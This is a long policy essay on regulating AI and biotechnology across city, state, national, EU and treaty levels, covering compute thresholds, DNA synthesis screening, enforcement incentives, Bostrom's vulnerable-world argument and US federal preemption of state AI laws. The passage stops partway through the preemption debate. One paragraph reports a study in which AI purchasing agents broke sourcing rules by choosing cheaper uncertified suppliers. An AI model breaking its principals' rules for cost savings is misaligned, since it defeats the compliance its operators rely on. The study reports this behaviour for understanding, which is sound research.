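# Multi-level regulation of AI and biotechnology, and the case for enforceable rules covering companies, militaries and small laboratories

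## The levels of regulation, the three kinds of actor, and what enforceable means

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology, the engineering of living things and their genetic material, fall under several layers of law. These include city and state rules, national and European Union (EU) law, and treaties between countries. Lawmakers built these layers at different times and for different purposes, and they miss a good many actors. For example, a privately funded laboratory can fall outside a rule that binds a university, as can a start-up outside one that binds Google. Policy researchers therefore ask whether one binding framework could cover large companies, armed forces and small research groups. Much of the disagreement arises because writers use words such as "binding" and "comprehensive" to mean different things.

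### Why AI and biotechnology appear together

Both technologies are dual-use, meaning the same tool can help make a vaccine or a weapon. Both have also become cheaper to misuse. The first human genome took thirteen years and $2.7 billion to sequence. By 2024, a laboratory could sequence one in under a day for $600 (Patrick and Barton, *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*). Language models can also replace some of the know-how that once took decades to acquire, by helping users search the literature and troubleshoot laboratory procedures, according to the Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*.

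Regulators also see a similar opportunity in both fields, because each depends on a limited number of physical suppliers. Training a leading AI model takes scarce advanced chips, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments allow access to the newest chips only for those who accept oversight. Someone who designs a pathogen on a computer still needs a company or a machine to make the DNA. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* counts this step among the few chokepoints between digital design and biological capability.

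The comparison has limits. A trained AI model is a file, and once someone publishes or steals it, others can copy it at almost no cost and no authority can recall it. But somebody still has to run the copy, whereas a contagious organism spreads without anyone deciding to spread it.

Size is also a more useful guide for regulators in AI than in biology. The most capable AI models have so far come from very large computing clusters, so a regulator can find their makers by looking for those clusters. In biology, one person at a bench may be enough to create a serious risk. Patrick and Barton recount how a graduate student, working alone in a high-containment laboratory in 2016, pricked her finger while handling chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, and reported the accident only after doctors had diagnosed her. If the virus had been one that passes easily between people, the delay of a few days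 could have allowed it to spread.

### Four levels of regulation

A level of regulation is the tier at which an authority makes or enforces a rule. *Sub-national* rules come from states, provinces and cities. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, puts safety and disclosure duties on developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The state's governor signed AB 1864, a biotechnology law, on 30 September 2026. It bars companies from making or selling synthetic DNA and RNA in California, or the benchtop machines that print them, unless they carry out synthesis screening. This means checking orders, and the customers who place them, before delivery. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, a local committee issues permits for work with recombinant or synthetic biological agents, according to the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Laboratory Biosafety*.

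*National* rules apply across one country. China's 2023 measures on generative AI put duties on companies that offer it to the public. In the United States, any laboratory that holds certain dangerous pathogens or toxins, called select agents, must register with the federal government.

*Supranational* rules bind people and companies directly in several member states, and EU law is the main example. The EU AI Act requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them for risk. A 2003 EU regulation keeps genetically modified food off the market until the EU authorises it.

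*International* rules bind states. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and the Biological Weapons Convention prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents that have no peaceful purpose. Chesterman (2021) points out in *Weapons of Mass Disruption* that international law generally binds a state only to prohibitions it has accepted, and rarely applies inside a state without its consent. So a treaty usually applies to a company or laboratory only through the national law that a government passes to implement it.

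Rules at different levels can diverge. California's AB 1864, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), turns every "should" in a September 2024 federal guidance document into a requirement, and applies that version until the state legislature decides otherwise. Five weeks after the governor signed the bill, the White House replaced the federal document. Suppliers in California will have to follow the old version unless federal law overrides the state's (preemption).

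A rule's level does not determine how binding it is. *Binding law* applies whether or not the actor agrees to it, while a *voluntary commitment* holds only as long as the signatory keeps to it. The accord that technology leaders signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, a promise to "self-police", as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports. Screening by DNA suppliers has also been voluntary for years. In Gammack's *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, a supplier's executive complains that a competitor who skips the checks may win the order.

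A *funding condition* lies between the two. The federal policy of 5 November 2026 requires recipients of federal life-science money to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, violators can lose their funding immediately and stay ineligible for up to five years. The policy places no duty on laboratories that take no federal money.

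### FLOP and compute thresholds

Many AI rules use amounts of computation to define whom they cover. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation by a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. Total FLOP measures the computation used to train a model. (FLOPS, which stands for floating-point operations per second, measures a machine's speed.) A *compute threshold* is an amount of computation or hardware above which legal duties begin.

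SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that speed, each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. Reaching the threshold would therefore take roughly 30,000 chips running for a little over three months, which no small research group would do by accident.

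Lawmakers use training compute because it is relatively easy to measure, but it is a weak measure of the risk they care about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for risk, and training compute as an even less direct one. Better data and algorithms can also produce a leading model with less compute, as Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in *Frontier AI Regulation* when they suggested compute as an initial way to identify such models. A compute threshold therefore works best as a filter. Regulators can use it to choose which models to examine, then test those models to judge how dangerous they are.

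It is harder to decide how the threshold should change over time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes raising it so that it covers only a small number of frontier systems. That keeps the burden low, but a capability that alarmed regulators one year may fall below the threshold a few years later, when many more developers have it.

Thresholds also give people a reason to split their work into pieces that each fall below the line. SB 53 counts the computation used for later fine-tuning together with the original training run, as Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* notes. In biotechnology, the new federal screening policy covers orders of 50 or more nucleotides, the "letters" of DNA and RNA, and the Belfer Center wants suppliers to look for dangerous sequences that a customer has divided among several orders.

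### Three kinds of actor

A *large company* is one big enough to bear the main duties of a regulatory regime. A *small lab* is a company, university group or private laboratory below that size. A *military* is a state's armed forces and the ministry that directs them.

Legislators choose where to draw the line between large and small. Under SB 53, anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold is a "frontier developer", but most of the obligations fall only on "large" ones. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, these are developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. An earlier version of the bill drew the line at $100 million. Its sponsors raised the figure and dropped a requirement for independent audits to address opposition, according to an analysis by the California Assembly.

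Organisations do not always fit within one class. For example, a start-up with $5 million in revenue and substantial investment could rent a large cluster and train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP. California would classify it as a frontier developer but exempt it from most of the statute, even though its model could be as capable as Google's.

Or suppose that a defence ministry licenses a commercial model. A private company trained the model under civilian law, and the ministry may use it in secret. On Chesterman's account of state responsibility, whether a government is responsible for what the model does depends on who is using it. A government is responsible for the AI systems that its agencies and subcontractors use, even when a system goes beyond its instructions, but it is not directly responsible for the acts of private firms.

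A university laboratory with a defence contract is even harder to classify. It has few staff but its work serves a military purpose, and if the contract counts as federal life-science funding, it must also follow the screening policy. A private laboratory doing identical work for an investor does not have to follow that policy. Rules that apply to an activity, such as holding a listed pathogen or starting a training run of a certain size, reduce the need to classify the actor.

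"Covering everyone" could mean a *comprehensive framework*, a set of rules that gives every relevant kind of actor some duty, though not necessarily the same one. It could also mean a *uniform rule*, which imposes the same duty on every actor, whatever its size or purpose. If a ten-person laboratory cannot afford the audits that suit Google, that is an objection to a uniform rule but not to a comprehensive framework, which can give the laboratory a lighter duty. AB 1864 shows that a rule can be uniform among the actors it reaches without being comprehensive, because it holds every DNA supplier to one standard but expressly exempts customers.

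Writers also use "comprehensive" for the range of subjects a rule covers. Chesterman uses it in this sense when he calls comprehensive global regulation of AI "unrealistic and probably undesirable", and he proposes a few red lines for the gravest dangers instead. Those red lines could still apply to everyone. The Biological Weapons Convention, for example, forbids a narrow set of activities and requires each member state to forbid them to anyone on its territory.

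A rule has a *coverage gap* when it leaves out a class of actors or activities. Some gaps are deliberate. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53 September 2025*). *Leakage* occurs when an activity moves to a place or actor that the rule does not reach. According to ChinaTalk, about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, so under an American screening law alone, customers could still order from providers elsewhere.

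### What makes a rule enforceable

Enforcement requires a clear rule, detection of the breach, attribution to a responsible party, and a sanction large enough to deter. Chesterman finds international law ineffective where states disagree about the norm, cannot attribute the conduct, or impose inadequate consequences. Detection is separate from attribution because an inspector may know that a breach has occurred without knowing who committed it.

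AB 1864 is stronger on some of the four than on others. Its rule is fairly clear because it refers to a written federal document. Attribution is easy when the supplier is a company with a name and an address. For detection, though, the statute relies on suppliers to post a public statement that they comply, and it provides for no inspections. The sanction is a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per day of violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek in court.

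Law and economics offers a simple test of whether a sanction deters. Let *p* be the chance of being caught and penalised, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from the breach. A calculating actor complies when

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a company saves $2 million by skipping a safety test, the penalty is $10 million, and regulators catch one offender in ten. The expected penalty is 0.1 × $10 million, or $1 million, so skipping the test is still profitable. The regulator can raise the expected penalty to $3 million, more than the company saves, by catching three offenders in ten or by tripling the fine.

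Effort is often better spent on detection. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the condition to India's data-protection law, using illustrative figures in which compliance costs 100 million rupees a year, the maximum fine is 2.5 billion, and a breach costs the firm another billion in reputational damage. At these figures, the firm complies as long as the joint chance of a breach and a sanction exceeds about 3 percent, so compliance depends mainly on the regulator's capacity to detect violations.

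California's penalties are much smaller. A supplier that violated AB 1864 for a full year would pay at most $1.825 million. With a one-in-ten chance of being caught, its expected penalty would be about $180,000, and screening could well cost more than that. SB 53 caps its penalty at $1 million per violation, according to the California Legislature's analysis, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Better detection alone would not make up for fines this small.

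The condition also assumes that the actor cares about losing money. A fine on a defence ministry moves public funds from one account to another. A small company can lose no more than it owns, because it can go bankrupt. Patrick and Barton expect bioterrorists, particularly those who want the world to end, to be harder to deter than states. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that AI agents, programs that act on a user's behalf, do not by default value money or freedom, which makes it difficult to punish the agent itself.

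A stated penalty can even weaken a rule by making the penalty look like the price of breaking it. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found this effect in AI purchasing agents, which had to choose between certified suppliers and uncertified ones that cost little more than half as much. Under identical conditions, compliance differed by up to 46 percentage points among the twelve models tested. The experiment tested software rather than company directors, but companies that delegate purchasing to such agents will have the same problem.

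The largest omission is irreversible harm. A fine after a pandemic would not meaningfully compensate anyone, and no laboratory could pay one proportionate to the damage. For such cases, regulators look for controls that apply before a breach occurs. Anderljung and colleagues consider requiring developers to obtain a licence before releasing a frontier model, and perhaps before training one. The American screening policy requires a similar control in benchtop DNA synthesizers, which must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

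## The argument for one binding framework that covers everyone

The case for a binding, comprehensive framework rests on four premises:

1. The worst harms from AI and biotechnology cross borders.
2. If the rules exempt a class of actors, its members can still cause those harms, and dangerous work will move to them.
3. Rules without detection and sanctions burden the actors who comply and miss those who do not.
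4. No single level of regulation is enough, because national law has little reach abroad and international bodies have no police.

Advocates conclude that binding rules at several levels must cover companies, militaries and small labs. Different writers defend different premises of this argument, and some accept several of them but reject the conclusion.

### Harms that cross borders

Chesterman expects harmful AI systems to cross jurisdictions, and thinks lawyers may be unable to link some of them to any jurisdiction. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list two further reasons why researchers prefer international agreements to domestic law. The first is that governments need each other's help to check compliance, because the supply chain for AI hardware is global. The second is that countries competing without an agreement may neglect safety.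 In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that if a pathogen existed that one malicious person could use to kill billions, it would be unacceptable for even one state to lack safeguards.

Many harms are more local than this. Ullah and Sohail (2025), in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, give wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors as one reason for a binding treaty, but local police make those arrests, and the country's own courts can deal with them. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that each country has a very broad right to decide how it uses AI, which only catastrophic harms should limit.

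Advocates can answer that the premise concerns only the worst dangers. Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 percent of the world's population, which today would be more than 1.2 billion people, or a fall of more than half in global output that lasts over a decade. The global governance he discusses needs to handle dangers on that scale, but it does not need to make states cooperate on other matters. Even with a much lower threshold, the premise would leave out most of what AI laws now regulate, so it supports a framework that covers every kind of actor but only a few subjects.

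### Exempt actors and leakage

Ullah and Sohail warn that AI companies can choose host countries with weak oversight. They also criticise the Council of Europe's AI convention for letting states opt out on national security grounds. Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026) finds similar gaps in a possible agreement to restrain advanced AI. States might refuse to let anyone count the chips in their military data centres, smugglers might bring in unrecorded chips, and researchers might move to countries that do not cooperate.

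Even a small exemption can matter, because the danger depends on the number of untracked chips, not their share of the total. Suppose a country has three million advanced chips and inspectors can account for 99 percent of them. The remaining 30,000, working together, could reach SB 53's compute threshold within months.

Ball thinks partial coverage is good enough for now. Only a few firms build frontier systems, so a government can oversee them without hiring a large new staff. The most novel capabilities are also likely to appear at these firms first, which lets officials see what many others will soon be able to do. Barnett partly agrees, since most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

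However, a preview is useful only if someone acts on it. Ball himself expects a given capability to become about ten times cheaper within roughly a year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $1 million in two years, which a start-up could afford. Covering only the leading firms would therefore give governments some time in commercial AI. It would help less with militaries and biology, because a defence ministry can build a computing cluster as large as any company's, and dangerous biology does not require a large company.

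### Detection and sanctions

The third premise is that a voluntary rule costs money only to those who follow it. The DNA supplier described this problem when it complained that a less careful competitor might win the order. Chesterman doubts that industry self-restraint will preserve prohibitions on the gravest dangers, such as AI that nobody can contain. Ullah and Sohail point to UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI, which 193 states accepted but has no enforcement mechanism.

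Scientists have sometimes policed themselves successfully. In 1975, more than a hundred biologists met at Asilomar in California to agree on guidelines for recombinant DNA, then a new technique for splicing genes. They matched containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and deferred the most dangerous ones. Chesterman thinks this succeeded because almost all the biologists worked for public institutions and one meeting could bring together most of the world's leading researchers. AI developers are more scattered and compete with one another, so he expects norms among them to be hard even to monitor. Many countries also turned the Asilomar guidelines into laws or funding requirements soon afterwards, so the episode is weak evidence of how long norms last without sanctions.

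Legal liability is a more serious alternative to inspection. Tort law lets people sue whoever wrongfully harmed them, without the state having to inspect anyone in advance. *Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* argues that companies care about class actions and actual punishment. Ball accepts that courts can adapt the law to harms as they occur, but opposes liability as the main control on frontier developers. Most American tort cases end before trial, so courts set few precedents, and victims receive only about half of the money the system pays out. Claimants also tend to sue the richest party. Ball's example is Manus, a Chinese start-up's AI agent that used models from Alibaba and the American company Anthropic. If a business used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be the easiest target, however small its share of the blame.

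Liability is compatible with the third premise, since a lawsuit is a way to detect and punish a wrong. Private claimants can do some of an inspector's work when they know who harmed them and that party can pay. Liability is far less useful against what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the few people who would destroy civilisation even if they would suffer greatly for it. He argues that deterrence would fail against them even if the police were certain to catch every one.

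### Several levels, or competing regulators

Nuclear history gives Chesterman a reason to accept the fourth premise. In 1946 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed an international organisation with exclusive control over atomic power, from raw materials to power plants. The Soviet Union distrusted Western motives and rejected the plan. For AI, Chesterman wants international bodies to coordinate while states do most of the enforcing. Barnett starts from the national level and reaches a similar conclusion. A government that restrains its own developers risks falling behind its rivals, so it cannot sustain the restraint for long unless it can verify that those rivals are restraining theirs.

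Ball would prefer regulators to compete. In his plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety standards and audit AI developers once a year. Participation is voluntary, and developers that earn a certificate are protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of a model, unless they have been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator ignores violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer it certified then loses the protection. Ball includes this penalty so that developers will avoid the most lenient regulator.

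He expects private bodies to adopt new technology faster than a government agency would, and to experiment with different methods. Speed is an advantage when rules need frequent updates. One draft treaty that Scholefield and colleagues review would have states meet in Geneva at least once a year to revise its compute threshold, while two other researchers think such thresholds need revision as often as every couple of months.

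But Ball's plan reaches only actors who value protection from lawsuits. It offers nothing to someone planning an attack, and little to an army. The collective penalty could also be hard to use. If one private regulator certified most of the industry, a government might hesitate to revoke its licence because that would expose all those firms to lawsuits at once.

Private regulators could also operate inside a binding framework. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark's work on "regulatory markets" inspired Ball's plan. In a passage he quotes, they say that companies must choose a regulator but may switch. Ball's case is therefore stronger against a single government agency than against binding rules.

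### Surveillance and concentrated power

Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion. The premises show that a narrower arrangement would leave gaps, but closing them might be impossible or do more harm than leaving them open.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", by Nick Bostrom, is the best-known discussion of this problem. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (moderately harmful or mixed). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition,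 states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, there is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few want destruction. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

Bostrom considers two remedies, which correspond roughly to small labs and militaries. *Preventive policing* means watching people closely enough to stop an attack while someone is still preparing it. *Global governance* deals with states, because a government with perfect control over its own citizens might still build a devastating weapon. The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be over 8,000 people worldwide. A system that stopped 99 percent of them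 would still miss about 80. As an example of such policing, he imagines everyone wearing cameras and microphones around the neck, with AI analysing the recordings as they arrive.

Bostrom acknowledges that despots could use the surveillance to protect themselves from rebellion, and that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology took control of it, they might never allow anyone to try an alternative. He does not say whether the benefits outweigh these risks.

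His critics are more definite. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* argues that mass surveillance is neither necessary nor sufficient, because good vaccines or protective equipment might also defeat an engineered virus, and a state that could watch everyone might still choose not to prevent a pandemic. Readers discussing the essay replied that a black ball of this kind is, by definition, one that defeats such defences. One added that some dangerous technologies need to work only once, while protection may have to work everywhere. These replies defend the logic of the hypothesis but do not show that any real technology fits the definition. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that the world is becoming more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

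Surveillance might even create attackers. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who want to destroy civilisation. He names the effect after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade Earth after Red Guards beat her father to death. A novel is not evidence of how common this is, but if repression doubled the number of would-be attackers, the system that missed 80 people would miss 160. Ćirković prefers to map dangerous technologies in advance and steer research away from them.

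The surveillance objection applies mainly to a uniform rule, under which the authorities would watch everyone in the same way. A graded framework could focus its duties on dangerous materials and equipment. Bostrom suggests background checks for staff in some laboratories, and having a few closely monitored suppliers provide synthetic DNA instead of letting anyone buy a machine that makes it. He cautions that such measures would protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only temporarily.

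Grading the duties does less to address concentrated power. Ball warns that monitoring hardware inside AI chips could give a government a back door into all the AI computing done on them. A government could abuse that access even if small labs had very light duties. Dividing authority among several levels would help, as would Bostrom's suggestion that a monitoring system operate only when several independent parties consent.

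### The cost to research

Scientists also worry that regulation will slow ordinary research. Durrani (2023), in *Regulating AI will slow the pace of science*, doubts that top-down regulation is the best approach. The Royal Society of Biology's *Regulating revolutions* cites the EU's directive on genetically modified organisms as a warning. It says the directive for years effectively prevented any genetic changes to crops and animals meant for human consumption, even as the techniques changed drastically.

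A graded framework can avoid much of this burden, but only if its lowest threshold is set sensibly. Scholefield and colleagues describe several tiered proposals. Under Tolga Bilge's, a joint international laboratory would develop models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody could develop one above 2.5 × 10²⁵, a quarter of the level at which California begins to regulate. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would set their threshold at 10²¹. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed would reach that in 29 days, and a university group with eight of them would need less than four days. A duty that began there would cover a great many researchers, so it would have to be very light, such as a short notification.

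Even if lawmakers grade restrictions carefully, some will fall on research. Better algorithms weaken compute thresholds, so Barnett expects governments would have to limit some AI research to restrain progress for more than a few months. One method he considers is tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work. An exemption for small university groups would defeat the purpose, because a small group can discover a better algorithm.

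### Rees's doubt about enforcement

The astronomer Martin Rees wants more regulation of biotechnology but doubts that anyone can enforce it worldwide. In Project Syndicate's *The Biomedicine Threat*, he calls effective worldwide enforcement "virtually impossible", and he told the Academy of Achievement that it would be as hopeless as enforcing the drug laws or the tax laws. Modifying a virus takes only modest equipment, which many universities and companies have. Nuclear weapons are different, he said, because nobody can build one in a garage and the work is conspicuous enough to inspect.

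The comparison with taxes may be too optimistic for biology. A government can tolerate some tax evasion because it still collects money from everyone else, but even one release of a pandemic virus could be intolerable. Grading the duties helps only a little. Honest laboratories have less reason to hide from a light duty, so inspectors have fewer places to search, but a determined attacker will evade a light duty as readily as a heavy one.

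Rees's point about nuclear work is more encouraging for the regulation of large AI projects. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced AI chips, as Barnett notes, and the largest data centres are about as conspicuous as a nuclear plant. In biology, Rees sees no way to eliminate the risk, but he still wants governments to work hard at reducing it, including through surveillance. His objection is therefore strongest against a framework that promises complete prevention.

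### American opposition

The most immediate obstacle is political. On 19 November 2026, President Donald Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and will not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He acknowledged in the same speech that AI has "some bad elements". Chinese President Xi Jinping used the previous year's summit to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set rules, as Newsmax's *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025) reports.

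The R Street Institute's *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* makes a broader version of the objection. It calls a worldwide AI regulator unwise and unlikely to work, because no major power will agree to hold back its own AI while its adversaries advance theirs. But it accepts that treaties and sanctions can help against some malicious uses, as they have with nuclear and chemical weapons.

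Lighter duties for small labs would not satisfy Trump, who objects to any international regulation. His administration has nevertheless reached one understanding with China about militaries, the actors that states are usually least willing to constrain. According to VOA, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Neither government put the agreement in a written statement after the talks, so outsiders cannot tell what would count as a breach or detect one.

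*Defeatism on AI regulation is counter productive* argues that people who call AI treaties impossible pay too much attention to the United States. It lists the EU, China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the jurisdictions that have passed laws governing AI. These laws show that binding rules can advance without the United States, at least at the national and supranational levels. However, they do not bind the American armed forces, and they apply to American companies mainly through their business abroad.

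A later president could also change the policy. Barnett classifies a state's refusal to accept international verification as reversible, the spread of AI hardware as difficult to reverse, and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. If the United States agreed to a treaty only after such a release, inspectors would have to look for copies of the model on far smaller clusters than those used to train it.

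## Dividing powers inside the United States and the European Union

The United States and the EU each have a court that can order a lower level of government to give way, which a worldwide framework would lack. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, and the Supreme Court makes the final decision on whether the two conflict. The EU's Court of Justice has held since 1964 that EU law takes priority over national law. Layered regulation should therefore have its best chance of working in these two places.

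### Floors and ceilings

Federal law can displace, or preempt, state law even when Congress does not mention the states. Courts infer preemption when nobody could obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs Congress's goals. When Congress writes a preemption clause, it can choose between a floor and a ceiling. A *floor* sets a minimum that states may exceed, as many do with the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. A *ceiling* stops states from demanding anything stricter. The Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026) describes a draft food law with a ceiling, which would displace any state rule "not identical to" the federal one. A state that had banned a packaging chemical could lose its ban if federal regulators allowed the chemical.

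Suppose federal law gives AI developers 72 hours to report an accident, one state gives them 15 days, and another gives them 24 hours. If the federal law is a ceiling, the deadline is 72 hours everywhere. If it is a floor, the deadline is 72 hours in the first state and 24 hours in the second.

Whole laws are harder to compare than deadlines. The strict state might require reports only from companies with revenue above $500 million, while the federal law also covers smaller ones. A judge would then have to decide whether to compare the two laws clause by clause or as a whole.

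### What the three state laws require

California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days. But the civil penalty applies only to large developers, so a small developer that fails to report breaks the law but does not risk that fine. SB 53 also bars California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

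New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). It requires a similar framework from large developers but gives them only 72 hours to report an incident to a new office inside the state's financial regulator. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026 to increase transparency and accountability for the largest AI models, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. A bill that passes the Illinois legislature before June takes effect on the following 1 January unless its text names another date.

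### Federal pressure without a federal statute

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also denied part of a federal broadband programme's funding to any state whose AI laws the administration considers "onerous".

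An executive order instructs federal officials and cannot repeal a state law, so the task force must persuade a court that the Constitution or an existing federal statute displaces the law it is challenging. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, suggested that a law like Colorado's AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. The FTC's theory looks especially weak against the frontier laws, because Congress has not passed a frontier safety statute for them to conflict with.

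Colorado and Utah have both backed away from AI rules that the federal government opposed. In May, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a lighter law before any court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI. In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill, HB 286, with the same compute threshold as California's. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to this "unfixable" bill, which died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Legislators in both states may have had other reasons. Still, a state that fears a lawsuit or the loss of federal money may retreat without learning whether it would have won in court.

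### The FRONTIER Act

Congress could settle the matter by statute but has so far declined. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have preempted state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the draft could displace all three state frontier laws, but the Washington Examiner reported that the Illinois law would survive.

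In July the sponsors put the main safety provisions into a separate bill, H.R. 9925, and narrowed the preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has three tiers, and each tier adds to the duties of the one below:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
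| Large | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; pay for an independent audit every year |
| Very large | Also had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years | Hire a licensed organisation to assess, at least every six months, whether the safeguards are adequate |

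Because the federal bill counts spending, it can cover companies that California treats as small. A start-up with $60 million in revenue over three years and $1 billion in AI spending would be large under the federal bill but far below California's revenue threshold of $500 million a year.

Unlike SB 53, the bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce order a developer to suspend work on a model or stop using it if the model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final order up to 90, renewable on new findings. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day.

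In exchange, section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide what their own agencies buy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause matches preemption to the functions the bill takes over and targets the California, New York and Illinois laws. Those states would have some room to argue that duties already in force are not "new".

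The bill's limits on states and its federal duties cover similar subjects but different developers. The federal duties begin at 10²⁶ operations, but section 9 defines an AI developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model. A state therefore could not require a developer below the threshold to report a dangerous incident, and the federal bill would not require it either. This gap in coverage of small labs would widen as training became more efficient, because the Commerce Department could raise the compute threshold but not lower it.

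On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which more protective state laws would remain in force. If the final text follows the summary, states could again regulate small developers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that the revision also expands incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November, so it was unclear how courts would judge whether a state law is "more protective".

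If H.R. 9925 doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will expire and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In the next Congress, Democrats will have majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in a full House and 67 in the Senate. A federal floor would therefore need Trump's signature or many Republican votes.

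### One national rulebook or state experiments

Supporters of a ceiling mainly cite cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), told a Washington panel in December that states make conflicting demands. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information needed to do so. He added that inconsistent rules burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). An industry-backed group quoted in Semafor's *Debatable* counts about 1,200 state proposals and laws and says start-ups would find them almost impossible to navigate.

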